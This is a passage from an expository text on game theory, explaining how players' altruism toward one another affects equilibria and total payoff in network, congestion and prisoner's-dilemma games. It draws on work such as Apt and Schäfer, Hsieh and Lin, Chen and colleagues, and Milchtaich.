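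With four students and doubling, this is the 1/3 we found above. With many students it approaches 1/2, because givers get back less of their own money. Apt and Schäfer point out that experimenters have observed both patterns this formula predicts. People free ride more in larger groups and less when the multiplier is higher.

Unlike the price of anarchy and the price of stability, the selfishness level depends only on the temptation to leave the optimum, not on how bad the equilibrium is. If the friends got 0.1 each instead of 1 when both goof off, the price of stability would rise from 2 to 20, but the selfishness level would still be 1. Apt and Schäfer prove that for any positive selfishness level and any price of stability above 1, there is a game with both.

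In another of their examples, players each choose a facility and split its cost equally with its other users. The price of anarchy can be as high as the number of players. The selfishness level depends instead on the costs of the facilities, and is zero if the most expensive one costs at most twice as much as the cheapest.

A low selfishness level doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because other equilibria may remain. At exactly α = ½, the two friends are indifferent between working and goofing off, so all four outcomes are equilibria. Working together is the unique equilibrium only when α is above ½.

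The measure is also less informative when players can adjust their actions continuously. If the centre reduces its effort from 4 to 3.9 at the star's optimum, it gains 0.145 while total payoff falls by 0.005, a ratio of 29. This ratio grows without limit as the reduction gets smaller, so the star's selfishness level is infinite, even though α = ½ is enough to close half of the gap. Apt and Schäfer find that the level is also infinite for games in which competing firms choose quantities and for games in which players overuse a shared resource.

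Researchers now use the altruism scale to train learning agents. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) replaces payoffs with their logarithms, so that agents who care about the group also favour a more equal division of payoffs.

### Caring only about some people

People usually care more about friends than about strangers. In a network game, though, players often choose the same actions whether they care about everyone or only about their neighbours. A player's action directly affects only their own payoff and their neighbours' payoffs, so caring about people further away doesn't change their choice.

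The choice matters when the people I care about are not the people I affect. Rahn and Schäfer describe a friendship model with a separate weight α_ij for each pair of players. In the linear-quadratic game, the best response is then

x_i = b_i + φ Σ_j (g_ij + α_ij g_ji) x_j.

If the two leaves of the star care about each other but not about the centre, nothing changes. If only the centre is altruistic, and it cares about the leaves as much as about itself, it chooses 2.667 and each leaf chooses 1.667. Total payoff rises from 3.510 to 4.111. Each leaf's material payoff rises from 1.020 to 1.389, but the centre's falls from 1.469 to 1.333. If instead only the leaves are altruistic, and each cares about the centre as much as about itself, everyone chooses 2. The centre's material payoff rises to 2 and each leaf's falls slightly, to 1. One-sided altruism can therefore lower the altruist's own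 material payoff, whereas in this star everyone gains if all are equally altruistic.

Yu and colleagues ask how an organiser could strengthen the right ties in games where people choose whether to invest in something that helps their neighbours, such as wearing a mask in a pandemic. Suppose wearing a mask lowers my own payoff by 3 and raises the payoff of each of my four contacts by 2. I wear it if my altruism weights for these four people add up to at least 1.5. A public campaign could achieve this by raising all four weights to 0.375, or closer ties could do so by raising two of them to 0.75.

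Each measure has a cost, and the organiser wants the cheapest combination that makes the desired behaviour an equilibrium. If the organiser can apply each measure to any degree, linear programming can find this combination quickly. If each measure is all-or-nothing, the problem is NP-hard, even if each measure affects only one tie. The calculation assumes that people will follow the organiser's suggestion when several equilibria exist.

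### Caring about how others feel

Players may also care about each other's perceived payoffs. If my friend is happy because her brother is doing well, I may be happy for her, and so indirectly care about her brother.

Suppose each of n players gives a weight b to every other player's perceived payoff U_j:

U_i = u_i + b Σ_{j≠i} U_j.

Adding these equations up shows that the sum of perceived payoffs is V/(1 − (n − 1)b), provided that b is below 1/(n − 1). Substituting this back into each equation gives

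U_i = (u_i + bV/(1 − (n − 1)b))/(1 + b).

This is again a combination of a player's own payoff and the total, with

α = b/(1 − (n − 2)b).

With two players, the weight α on the other player's material payoff equals the weight b on their perceived payoff. With three, a weight of 1/3 on every other player's perceived payoff is equivalent to a weight of 1/2 on their material payoff, because each player also cares about the others' concern for one another. If b reaches 1/(n − 1), this feedback no longer converges, just as effort does not converge when links are too strong.

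Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet included concern for both kinds of payoff in a 2017 model of how money flows between people who care about each other. Hsieh and Lin draw on that model to argue that caring about others' utilities amounts to caring about their payoffs. The conclusion is right, but their formula for it is wrong. It implies that people who care only about others' perceived payoffs would behave selfishly.

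Players who care about their neighbours' perceived payoffs also care indirectly about players they aren't linked to. Suppose players in the star give a weight of 0.25 to each neighbour's perceived payoff. Relative to its own material payoff, leaf A then gives a weight of 0.267 to the centre's and 0.067 to leaf B's, although A and B aren't linked. The weight on B doesn't affect A's best response, because A's effort has no direct effect on B's material payoff. The weight on the centre does affect it, and is slightly above 0.25 because the centre also cares about B, who cares about the centre in turn.

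*The pursuit of happiness* (Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of feedback but lets the weights change. Each person's happiness depends on their own payoff, their neighbours' happiness and a baseline that stands for things like health and security. Caring about others reduces the weight on one's own payoff, and people adjust how much they care according to whether it makes them happier. A person tends to care more about neighbours whose happiness is high relative to that person's own payoff, while people with high payoffs tend to be selfish. Spite can arise only if someone's baseline is negative. In this model, α therefore depends on how well off people are, so a planner who changes their circumstances can't treat it as fixed.

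### Why total payoff leaves out the pleasure of helping

Once players care about each other, a planner could add up either material or perceived payoffs. Rahn and Schäfer, like Apt and Schäfer, add up the payoffs or costs of the original game, mainly to avoid counting the same benefit several times.

If all n players have the same α, the sum of their perceived payoffs is

(1 + (n − 1)α) V.

For a fixed α above zero, this is a positive multiple of V, so it ranks outcomes in the same order. The problem arises when comparing different values of α. Suppose the star's players become fully altruistic but can't change their efforts. Each now perceives the whole total of 3.510 as their own payoff, so the sum of perceived payoffs rises to 10.53, although nobody has more money, better grades or cleaner air.

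If people care more about some players than others, adding up perceived payoffs gives more weight to the players others care about most. If both leaves care about the centre's payoff as much as their own, and there is no other altruism, the sum counts the centre's payoff three times and each leaf's once. A planner who maximised this sum would favour the centre only because the leaves care about it.

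The sum of perceived payoffs is an even worse objective when players are spiteful. With three players and α = −1, it equals −V, so a planner who maximised it would minimise the players' total material payoff.

The case for including perceived payoffs is that concern for others can be a real part of a person's well-being. Princepe and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to be happy after a close friend or relative becomes happier, and that altruistic acts activate the brain's reward system. A measure that leaves out a parent's joy at a child's recovery will underestimate the recovery's value.

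Whether to include it depends on what α represents. If people help out of duty and would rather not have to, α explains their choices but isn't a benefit to them. If they enjoy others' success, it is a benefit, and a planner who leaves it out needs a reason, such as not wanting to favour popular people. We can't tell which is the case from choices alone, because both kinds of people may act the same way.

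Material payoffs are the better measure of whether altruism improves outcomes, because with perceived payoffs a change in attitudes would count as an improvement by definition. Perceived payoffs are more useful for predicting whether people will accept a change. When only the player at the centre of the star is altruistic, that player's material payoff falls from 1.469 to 1.333, but their perceived payoff rises from 3.510 to 4.111, so they would accept the loss.

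### A subsidy that replaces altruism

A planner can also leave players selfish and pay them for the benefits they create. Jackson and Zenou show that selfish players choose the optimal efforts if each receives a subsidy per unit equal to what that unit is worth to their neighbours:

s_i = φ Σ_j g_ij x_j, with the x_j at their optimal values.

In the star, the centre's subsidy is 0.25 × (3 + 3) = 1.5 per unit and each leaf's is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The subsidy works like a higher standalone return, so the centre's best response to the leaves' efforts of 3 each is 1 + 1.5 + 0.25 × 6 = 4, and each leaf's best response to 4 is 1 + 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 3. More central players receive a higher rate because their effort benefits others more.

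The planner pays the centre 6 and each leaf 3, or 12 in total. This is more than the total payoff of 5 and about eight times the gain of 1.490 over the equilibrium. The payments are this large because they cover every unit of effort, including effort the players would have made anyway.

If taxes on the players fund the subsidy, it is a transfer and doesn't change total payoff. With the subsidies but before the taxes, the players would have 8, 4.5 and 4.5, for a total of 17. Subtracting the 12 in taxes brings the total back to 5.

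The taxes must be lump-sum, meaning that they don't depend on effort, or they would cancel some of the incentive. If the centre owes 6 and each leaf owes 3, all three get more than at the selfish equilibrium. If each owes 4, the centre gets 4 but the leaves get only 0.5 each, about half their payoff at the selfish equilibrium. The subsidy still produces the largest total, but the leaves would vote against it.

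Governments raise much of their money through taxes that discourage work or trade. If each euro of revenue destroys more than about 12 cents of value elsewhere, raising 12 for the subsidy destroys more value than the 1.490 the subsidy adds. If players were partly altruistic, with α = ½, they would already take half of their neighbours' benefit into account, so half the subsidy would be enough and the outlay would fall to 6.

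The planner also needs to know the network and everyone's returns to set the right rates. Altruists need less information, since each has to know only how their effort affects their neighbours. But the planner can't order people to be altruistic.

### Estimating altruism from friendships

To apply this to real people, we need to know both φ and α. If all links are symmetric, equilibrium effort depends only on the product (1 + α)φ, so we can't determine each one from behaviour.

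Confusing the two can lead to badly wrong conclusions. Suppose we observe efforts of 2.435, 1.913 and 1.913 in the star. They could come from players with α = ½ and φ = 0.25, whose total payoff is 0.705 below the maximum, or from selfish players with φ = 0.375. At the higher link strength, total payoff has no maximum, so the loss would appear unlimited.

Hsieh and Lin use one-way friendships to separate α from φ. Suppose Ann names Ben as a friend, but he doesn't name her. In Hsieh and Lin's model, Ann benefits from Ben's effort, but he doesn't benefit from hers. Ben therefore ignores how hard Ann works if he is selfish, but if he is altruistic he works harder when she does, because his effort is then worth more to her. So how strongly students respond to friends they have named measures φ, and how strongly they respond to students who have named them measures αφ. Dividing the second by the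 first gives α.

The model also includes a direct externality, η Σ_j g_ij x_j, in each student's payoff. A friend's smoking, for example, may harm me whether or not I smoke. This term doesn't change a selfish player's best response, so researchers couldn't estimate η from the behaviour of selfish students. But altruistic students smoke less if many others have named them as friends, because their smoking would harm those students. The effect of being named by one more student measures αη, so researchers can estimate η too.

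Hsieh and Lin applied the model to 2,926 students in 24 American schools, using the Add Health survey, which asked students to name their friends. Only 44% of the links were mutual. They also allowed for similar students becoming friends, since unobserved traits could affect both friendships and behaviour.

| | Grades | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| **Peer effect φ, selfish model** | 0.070 | 0.092 |
| **φ with altruism and direct externality** | 0.045 | 0.059 |
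| **φ also allowing for how friendships form** | 0.037 | 0.057 |
| **Altruism weight α** | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| **Direct externality η** | −0.08 | −0.28 |

Including altruism and the direct externality in the model reduces the estimated peer effect by 36% for both outcomes. For grades, altruism alone accounts for a reduction of only 13%. The estimates fall because many of the students who name someone are also named by that person. A model that leaves out a student's response to those who name them attributes part of it to those they name.

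The negative direct externalities suggest that friends' good grades create competitive pressure and that friends' smoking is harmful in itself. With φ = 0.037, a friend's higher grades still encourage a student to do better, so the same behaviour can improve someone's choices and also harm them directly.

The altruism weights are surprisingly high, implying that students care about others' payoffs about two-thirds as much as their own. If a student is influenced by someone who named them but whom they didn't think to name, this could look like altruism. Hsieh and Lin simulated missing links and found that realistic numbers of them caused only small biases, but the simulations can't rule out every other reason a student might respond to someone who named them.

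They interpret the similar weights for grades and smoking as evidence that altruism is a stable personal trait. However, they found no significant altruism in how many school clubs students joined or in how often students lied, skipped school or did dangerous things, which a stable trait should also affect. The estimate of altruism for smoking also depends heavily on how the model accounts for the harm from friends' smoking, because students' response to those who had named them was significant only when the model included the direct externality.

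## Checking whether more altruism raises total payoff

The parameter α measures how much players care about one another, but estimating it isn't enough to determine whether more altruism would raise their total payoff. More altruism raises total payoff in the three-player star, but leaves it unchanged or lowers it in some other games. The effect depends on who becomes more altruistic, how the others respond and which equilibrium the players reach.

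### When everyone becomes more altruistic together

In the linear-quadratic game with symmetric links, we can follow each component of the standalone returns separately, as we did when computing the loss. Take a component with eigenvalue μ and squared length β², and suppose every player has the same altruism weight α. At equilibrium, effort is 1/(1 − (1 + α)μ) times the return, and the component contributes

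½β² (1 − 2αμ) / (1 − (1 + α)μ)²

to total payoff. At the optimum it contributes ½β²/(1 − 2μ), so the players achieve a share of

(1 − 2μ)(1 − 2αμ) / (1 − (1 + α)μ)²

of what a planner could. Subtracting this from 1 gives the share they miss:

((1 − α)μ / (1 − (1 + α)μ))².

The derivative of the factor (1 − α)/(1 − (1 + α)μ) with respect to α is −(1 − 2μ)/(1 − (1 + α)μ)². It is negative if total payoff has a maximum, because 2μ is then below 1. So the missing share shrinks as α rises for every component with a loss, and reaches zero at α = 1. For the leading component of the star with φ = 0.25, the players achieve 70% of the optimum when selfish, 86% at α = ½ and 100% at α = 1. Above 1, they do too much for one another and the missing share grows again.

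The result doesn't depend on symmetric links. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, gives a general formula for the effect of raising everyone's α when no action is at a limit:

dV/dα = −(1 − α) ẋᵀHẋ.

Here ẋ lists how fast each action changes with α, and H_ij is the effect of j's action on i's marginal perceived payoff. Total payoff rises if H is negative definite, meaning that ẋᵀHẋ is negative for every ẋ other than zero. (One of the paper's theorems states the signs the wrong way round, but its proof has them right.)

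In the linear-quadratic game, H is −I + φG + αφGᵀ. If V is strictly concave, H is negative definite for every α from 0 to 1. For the software developer with 15 users, raising everyone's α from 0 to ½ increases total payoff from 12.2 to 32.3, which is still far below the maximum of 188.

### When altruism removes a bad equilibrium

Altruism can also change which equilibria exist. When players are selfish, the public goods star with three leaves has two equilibria. Total payoff is 7 in the one where only the centre contributes and 6.46 in the one where only the leaves do.

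Suppose everyone has altruism weight α and only the leaves contribute. If each leaf contributes e, one more unit is worth 1/√e to that leaf and 1/√(3e) to the centre. The leaf stops when

1/√e + α/√(3e) = 1,

which gives √e = 1 + 0.577α. The centre contributes nothing only if its first unit is worth no more than its cost:

1/√(3e) + 3α/√e ≤ 1.

Substituting for √e turns this into 0.577 + 3α ≤ 1 + 0.577α, so α can be at most 0.174. For larger α, in the only equilibrium, the centre contributes (1 + 3α)² and the leaves contribute nothing.

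As α rises to 0.174, the total payoff in the leaves' equilibrium increases only from 6.46 to 6.78. That equilibrium then disappears, and the lowest total payoff in any equilibrium jumps to 9.87.

Altruism also stabilises the equilibrium in which only the centre contributes, which is unstable when players are selfish. At α = 0.1, the centre contributes 1.69, and the leaves would contribute only if this fell below 1.21.

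### When only some players are altruistic

The results so far assume that everyone is equally altruistic. If only some players are altruistic, total payoff can fall even in the linear-quadratic game. Take a star with four leaves, b = 1 and φ = −0.2, so that every player's action harms their neighbours. The table compares selfish players with fully altruistic ones (α = 1).

| Who is altruistic | Centre's action | Altruistic leaves | Selfish leaves | Total payoff |
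|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 0.238 | – | 0.952 | 1.842 |
| **One leaf** | 0.250 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 1.835 |
| **All four leaves** | 0.294 | 0.882 | – | 1.808 |
| **Only the centre** | 0 | – | 1 | 2 |
| **Everyone** | 0 | 1 | – | 2 |

The altruistic leaf holds back to reduce the harm to the centre. The selfish centre responds by doing more, which harms all four leaves. The centre gains 0.003, while the altruist loses 0.004 and the other leaves together lose 0.007. If more leaves hold back, the centre does even more.

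Altruism works much better in the centre, because the centre's action harms four players. If the centre alone has an altruism weight of ¼ or more, it stops acting, and total payoff reaches its maximum of 2. A campaign for altruism in this network would therefore lower total payoff if it persuaded people at the edge instead of the centre.

Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, look for a general condition for such harm. They study a large population in which everyone interacts with everyone else, and each person either cooperates or defects. Selfish people choose the action that pays them more. Altruists choose the one that raises the population's average payoff. Two cooperators get R each and two defectors get P each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. If a share u of the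 population cooperates, the average payoff is

W(u) = (R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P.

Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can make the population worse off than if everyone were selfish only when W is convex and there are enough altruists. In their example, R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20. If everyone is selfish, everyone defects and gets 20. If at least 47% of the population is altruistic, there is an equilibrium in which 47% cooperate and the average payoff is 16, or 20% lower.

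That equilibrium is at the lowest point of W, so it is unstable. If slightly more people cooperated, every altruist would want to cooperate too. But if 60% of the population is altruistic and all of them cooperate, the average payoff is still only 16.3. It would return to 20 if they all stopped together, but no altruist wants to stop alone, because one fewer cooperator would lower the average further.

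When W is concave, altruists move the population towards W's only peak. With payoffs of R = 3, S = 1, T = 6 and P = 2, the average payoff rises from 2 to 3.125 once three-quarters of the population is altruistic.

This guarantee doesn't extend to networks with continuous actions. In the population game, only the share of cooperators matters, and altruists push it in the right direction. But one altruistic leaf in the four-leaf star lowers V, even though V is strictly concave, because the leaf's change indirectly moves the centre's action in the wrong direction.

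In *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) bound total travel time on parallel roads for any distribution of altruism among drivers. With linear delays and a continuum of drivers, total travel time is at most 1.07 times the minimum if everyone has α = ½. The bound is 1.14 if half the drivers are fully altruistic and half are selfish. For a given average level of altruism, the bound is lowest when all drivers are equally altruistic and highest when each is either fully altruistic or fully selfish.

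The fully altruistic drivers could also be a fleet under a planner's control. On parallel roads, a planner who controls a share s of the traffic can keep total travel time to at most 1/s times the minimum. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Bonifaci and others that no such guarantee exists for general road networks, even if the planner controls nearly all the traffic.

### Why full altruism can still end badly

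If everyone has α = 1, every player wants to maximise total payoff, so the social optimum is an equilibrium. But so is any other outcome where no player can raise total payoff by changing only their own action. The two colleagues who both use program B already have identical interests, so altruism doesn't help them reach A.

Altruism can even create a bad equilibrium, as in an example from Chen and colleagues. Three drivers share three main roads and three side roads. A main road with k drivers on it takes 2k minutes, and a side road with k drivers takes k minutes. Each driver can take a short route (one main road and one side road) or a long route (two main roads and one side road).

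If all three drivers take their short routes, they share no roads and need 3 minutes each. If all three take their long routes, two drivers use each main road and everyone needs 9 minutes. A driver who then switches alone to the short route saves 1 minute but adds 1 minute in total to the others' travel times. The sum of the three travel times stays at 27 minutes, so a fully altruistic driver has no reason to switch.

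A selfish driver would switch to save the minute. In this network, each driver is quicker on the short route whatever the others do, so selfish drivers always reach the optimum. Fully altruistic drivers may take three times as long.

The example doesn't depend on the exact tie. If the main roads took 1.9k minutes, switching alone would increase total travel time by 0.1 minutes, so an altruist would prefer not to switch.

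### How the worst case changes with altruism

Chen and colleagues extend the smoothness method to altruistic players and bound the price of anarchy for several classes of games. They count only material costs and payoffs. The table covers the case where everyone has the same α.

| | Worst-case ratio | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear congestion, individual players** | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
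| **Linear congestion, same choice of single resources for all** | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| **Linear congestion, continuum of players** | 4/(3 + 2α − α²) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| **Sharing the cost of facilities, n players** | n/(1 − α) | n | 2n | no limit |
| **Valid utility games** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Caragiannis and colleagues had already found the first two formulas for equilibria without randomisation. The first row reaches 3 in the example with main and side roads.

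The bounds for congestion and cost sharing get worse because a switch can harm many other people, which may stop an altruist from switching. Suppose ten people share a facility that costs 20, although one that costs 1 would serve them equally well. Each pays 2. A person who moves alone to the cheap facility pays 1, and the other nine together pay 2 more. A selfish person would move to save 1, but one with α = ½ counts the others' loss as 1, which equals the saving, and so is willing to stay.

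The same reluctance can keep a good outcome in place. Chen and colleagues prove that the price of stability in linear congestion games is at most 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. For ten people sharing costs, the upper bound falls from 2.93 to 1. An organisation that can recommend an equilibrium therefore has more reason to encourage altruism than one that can't.

When each player chooses a single resource from the same list, they can't get stuck in this way. If everyone is fully altruistic and one resource is too crowded, a single player can lower the total cost by moving. However, the formula for this case assumes that nobody randomises. If n players choose at random among n identical resources, their choices form an equilibrium at any level of altruism, and the expected total cost is 2n − 1 instead of n.

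With a continuum of drivers, altruism also helps when delays rise more steeply with traffic. If they rise with the fourth power, the worst-case ratio falls from 2.15 to 1.13 at α = ½. These bounds also apply to tolls that charge each driver for the delay they cause, where α measures how heavily drivers weigh the toll against their own travel time.

In valid utility games, every player earns at least what they add to the total, and an addition is worth less when more is already in place. Suppose one firm can open a shop in the north or the south of a town, and another can open one in the north or not at all. Each part of town with at least one shop adds 1 to the total. If the first firm opens in the north and the second stays out, the total is 1. Neither firm can raise it alone, although together they could reach 2. In these games, the worst-case ratio stays at 2 for any mix of altruism weights.

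For congestion games with individual players, unequal altruism weakens the guarantee considerably. If some players are fully altruistic and others are selfish, the bound on the price of anarchy is 7, though Chen and colleagues don't show that any game reaches it.

### Caring only about friends

An altruist may also care about only some of the people their choice affects. *The Price of Civil Society*, by Buehler, Goldman and colleagues, studies players who each choose one of several identical machines. A player's cost is the number of people on their machine. Selfish players spread out evenly, which is optimal. Altruistic players minimise the sum of their own cost and their friends' costs.

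Suppose there are four players and two machines, and one popular player is friends with the other three, who aren't friends with each other. If the popular player has one machine alone and the others share the second, total cost is 1 + 9 = 10, compared with 8 if they split two and two. One of the three could save 1 by moving, but that would raise the popular player's cost by 1. The two players left behind would save 2 in total, but the mover ignores this because they aren't the mover's friends. A player who cared about everyone would switch.

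Buehler and colleagues prove that the highest possible ratio of the worst equilibrium with friends to the worst selfish equilibrium is 10/8, or 5/4. With a continuum of players the maximum is 9/8, so the effect doesn't come only from having few players. If delays are convex but not linear, the ratio can be as high as the number of players.

The loss disappears if the friendships form separate groups in which everyone is friends with everyone else. If one group had put too many members on a crowded machine, a member who moved would help more friends than they harmed. Real friendships only partly fit this pattern, since two people with a mutual friend are often, but not always, friends themselves. With two machines, the ratio is at most 10/9 if more than 7/11 of the pairs with a mutual friend are friends.

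### Stable equilibria and tipping points

Even when all players are in the same position and equally altruistic, they can do worse than selfish or spiteful players would. Milchtaich shows that this depends largely on whether the equilibrium is stable. An equilibrium is stable if, when players move one by one from it to a nearby alternative, each move lowers the mover's perceived payoff on average. It is definitely unstable if each move raises that payoff on average.

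Suppose the equilibrium shifts continuously as everyone's α rises. Milchtaich proves that total payoff then rises if the equilibrium is stable all along and falls if it is definitely unstable.

An example is the earlier game, in which A yields 4 if a neighbour also chooses A and 0 otherwise, while B always yields 3. Let p be the probability that the neighbour chooses A. A player is indifferent between A and B when 4p(1 + α) = 3. Selfish players (α = 0) therefore have an equilibrium in which each chooses A with probability ¾ and expects a payoff of 3. At α = ½, the probability falls to ½ and the expected payoff to 2.5.

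Altruism can still help these players, because this equilibrium is unstable and they are unlikely to stay in it. If a player thinks the other is slightly more likely to choose A than in equilibrium, they should choose A for certain. The equilibrium probability of A is therefore a tipping point. Altruism lowers it from ¾ to ½, which makes it easier to reach the equilibrium where both choose A and get 4. The same can happen with a public good that becomes more productive as people contribute more.

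Milchtaich also has an example with only one equilibrium, a version of rock–paper–scissors. The table shows the payoffs of the player choosing the row.

| | Against rock | Against scissors | Against paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| **Scissors** | −6 | 0 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 1 | −3 | 0 |

In equilibrium, selfish players expect a payoff of −0.411, players with α = ¼ expect −0.422, and spiteful players with α = −½ expect −0.406. This equilibrium is unstable too. If a large population gradually copied the more successful choices, it would move away from the equilibrium.

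More altruism can do harm under some kinds of stability, though. In another version of the game, such a population would settle at the equilibrium, but raising α from 0 to ¼ lowers the expected payoff from 0.069 to 0.058. That equilibrium doesn't meet Milchtaich's stricter definition of stability.

A simpler test applies to two identical firms that choose how much to produce. If their total revenue is a concave function of total output, more concern for each other's profits can't lower those profits. Milchtaich gives an example with two equilibria where this condition fails. In the unstable equilibrium, both firms produce too much, and a little mutual spite would raise their profits.

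### Altruism and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the altruism a player needs can depend on what they expect the other to do. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives two cutoffs, using the payoffs R, S, T and P from above. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if α is at least

- (T − R)/(R − S) when the other player cooperates,
- (P − S)/(T − P) when the other player defects.

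For the two friends' project, both cutoffs are ½, but in general they differ. T − R is the temptation to take advantage of a cooperator, and P − S is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Cooperating with a cooperator takes more altruism than cooperating with a defector if the temptation is larger than the loss, and less if it is smaller.

When the possible loss is larger, the outcome can depend on what players expect. With R = 1, S = −2, T = 2 and P = 0, the cutoffs are 1/3 and 1. Suppose each player's α is private and drawn uniformly between these cutoffs. Then all players cooperate if they expect cooperation and defect if they expect defection. More altruism therefore doesn't guarantee a better outcome unless expectations also change.

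In Hill and colleagues' population game, W is strictly convex exactly when this same condition, P − S > T − R, holds. In both models, cooperating does more for the total when others cooperate too, so altruists may need to act together.

When the temptation is larger, the result is more predictable. With R = 5, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 1, and α spread evenly between the two cutoffs, there is only one equilibrium in which all players use the same rule. In this equilibrium, the 57% of players with α above 0.49 cooperate.

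Hashidate compares the model with an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, in which T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1. As R rose from 3 to 4, 5 and 6, the share of subjects who cooperated rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and 60%. This increase fits the model. If the subjects had guessed these shares correctly, the cutoffs would have been 0.39, 0.39, 0.34 and 0.20. The first two cutoffs are almost the same, although cooperation differed by 11 percentage points, so altruism and correct beliefs can't explain the whole pattern.

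Players can also fail to cooperate because they doubt their own beliefs. Hashidate shows that a player who guards against having overestimated others' altruism may defect, even if the original estimate was correct and would have supported cooperation.

### The paradox of strategic altruism

Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about altruism, but they ask a different question because they study Berge equilibrium rather than Nash equilibrium. In a Berge equilibrium, the other players can't raise any one player's payoff, even if they all change their actions together. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate in a Berge equilibrium.

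Savva and colleagues study how to design rules for such people, for example a voting procedure, when the designer doesn't know how they rank the possible outcomes. For every combination of rankings, the equilibria must produce exactly the outcomes the designer wants. The designer also wants the result to be weakly Pareto-efficient, which means never choosing an outcome if everyone prefers the same alternative.

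They prove that if people can have any strict ranking of the outcomes, the only efficient rules are dictatorships, which always choose the favourite outcome of one fixed person.

Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler proved the same impossibility for self-interested people in 1978, but only for groups of two. With three or more, other rules work, such as letting one person choose which of the others decides. For people who follow Berge equilibrium, the impossibility holds for groups of any size. Savva and colleagues also prove that a designer can achieve any goal with self-interested people that is achievable with people who follow Berge equilibrium, but not the reverse. They call this the "altruism tax".

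A Berge equilibrium is hard to achieve because the outcome has to be each person's favourite among all those that everyone else could bring about together. In a large group, the others can usually bring about many outcomes. Rules that meet this requirement for one set of rankings make it harder to meet for another.

None of this shows whether a higher α would help players in a given network game, where the payoffs and rules are fixed and a planner doesn't need one procedure that works for all possible preferences. The theorem also uses only rankings of outcomes, so it involves no total payoff. Even for designing rules, the results are better if only one equilibrium has to be good. Savva and colleagues cite work by Kucuksenel in which, under this weaker requirement, more altruism tends to bring the supply of a public good closer to the efficient level.

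Berge players also differ from players with α = 1, because they ignore their own costs. If nobody can exert more than 10 units of effort in the three-player star with φ = 0.25, there are two Berge equilibria. Total payoff is −20 in the equilibrium where everyone exerts 10 units, and zero in the one where everyone exerts none. Selfish players get a total of 3.51, and players with α = 1 get the maximum total of 5.

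### A checklist for predicting the effect

To predict whether more altruism will raise total payoff in a particular game:

1. Find out whose α will rise. If it is only some players', work out how the others will respond, and whether their response does more harm than the altruists prevent.
2. Compare the people each player cares about with the people their action affects. If the first group leaves out some of the second, a player may refuse a switch that would help the group.
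3. If everyone's α rises equally, actions are continuous and none is at a limit, compute H. If it is negative definite and α is below 1, a small increase in α raises total payoff, provided that it changes anyone's action.
4. If the equilibrium is unstable, don't judge altruism by the payoff there. Find out which way the tipping point moves and where play goes from it.
5. If players choose among a few distinct actions, look for outcomes that several players could improve together but none could improve alone. A higher α can turn these into equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma, R + P > S + T is a warning sign.
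6. List the equilibria before and after the change. Compare the best ones if someone can recommend an equilibrium and the worst ones if nobody can.
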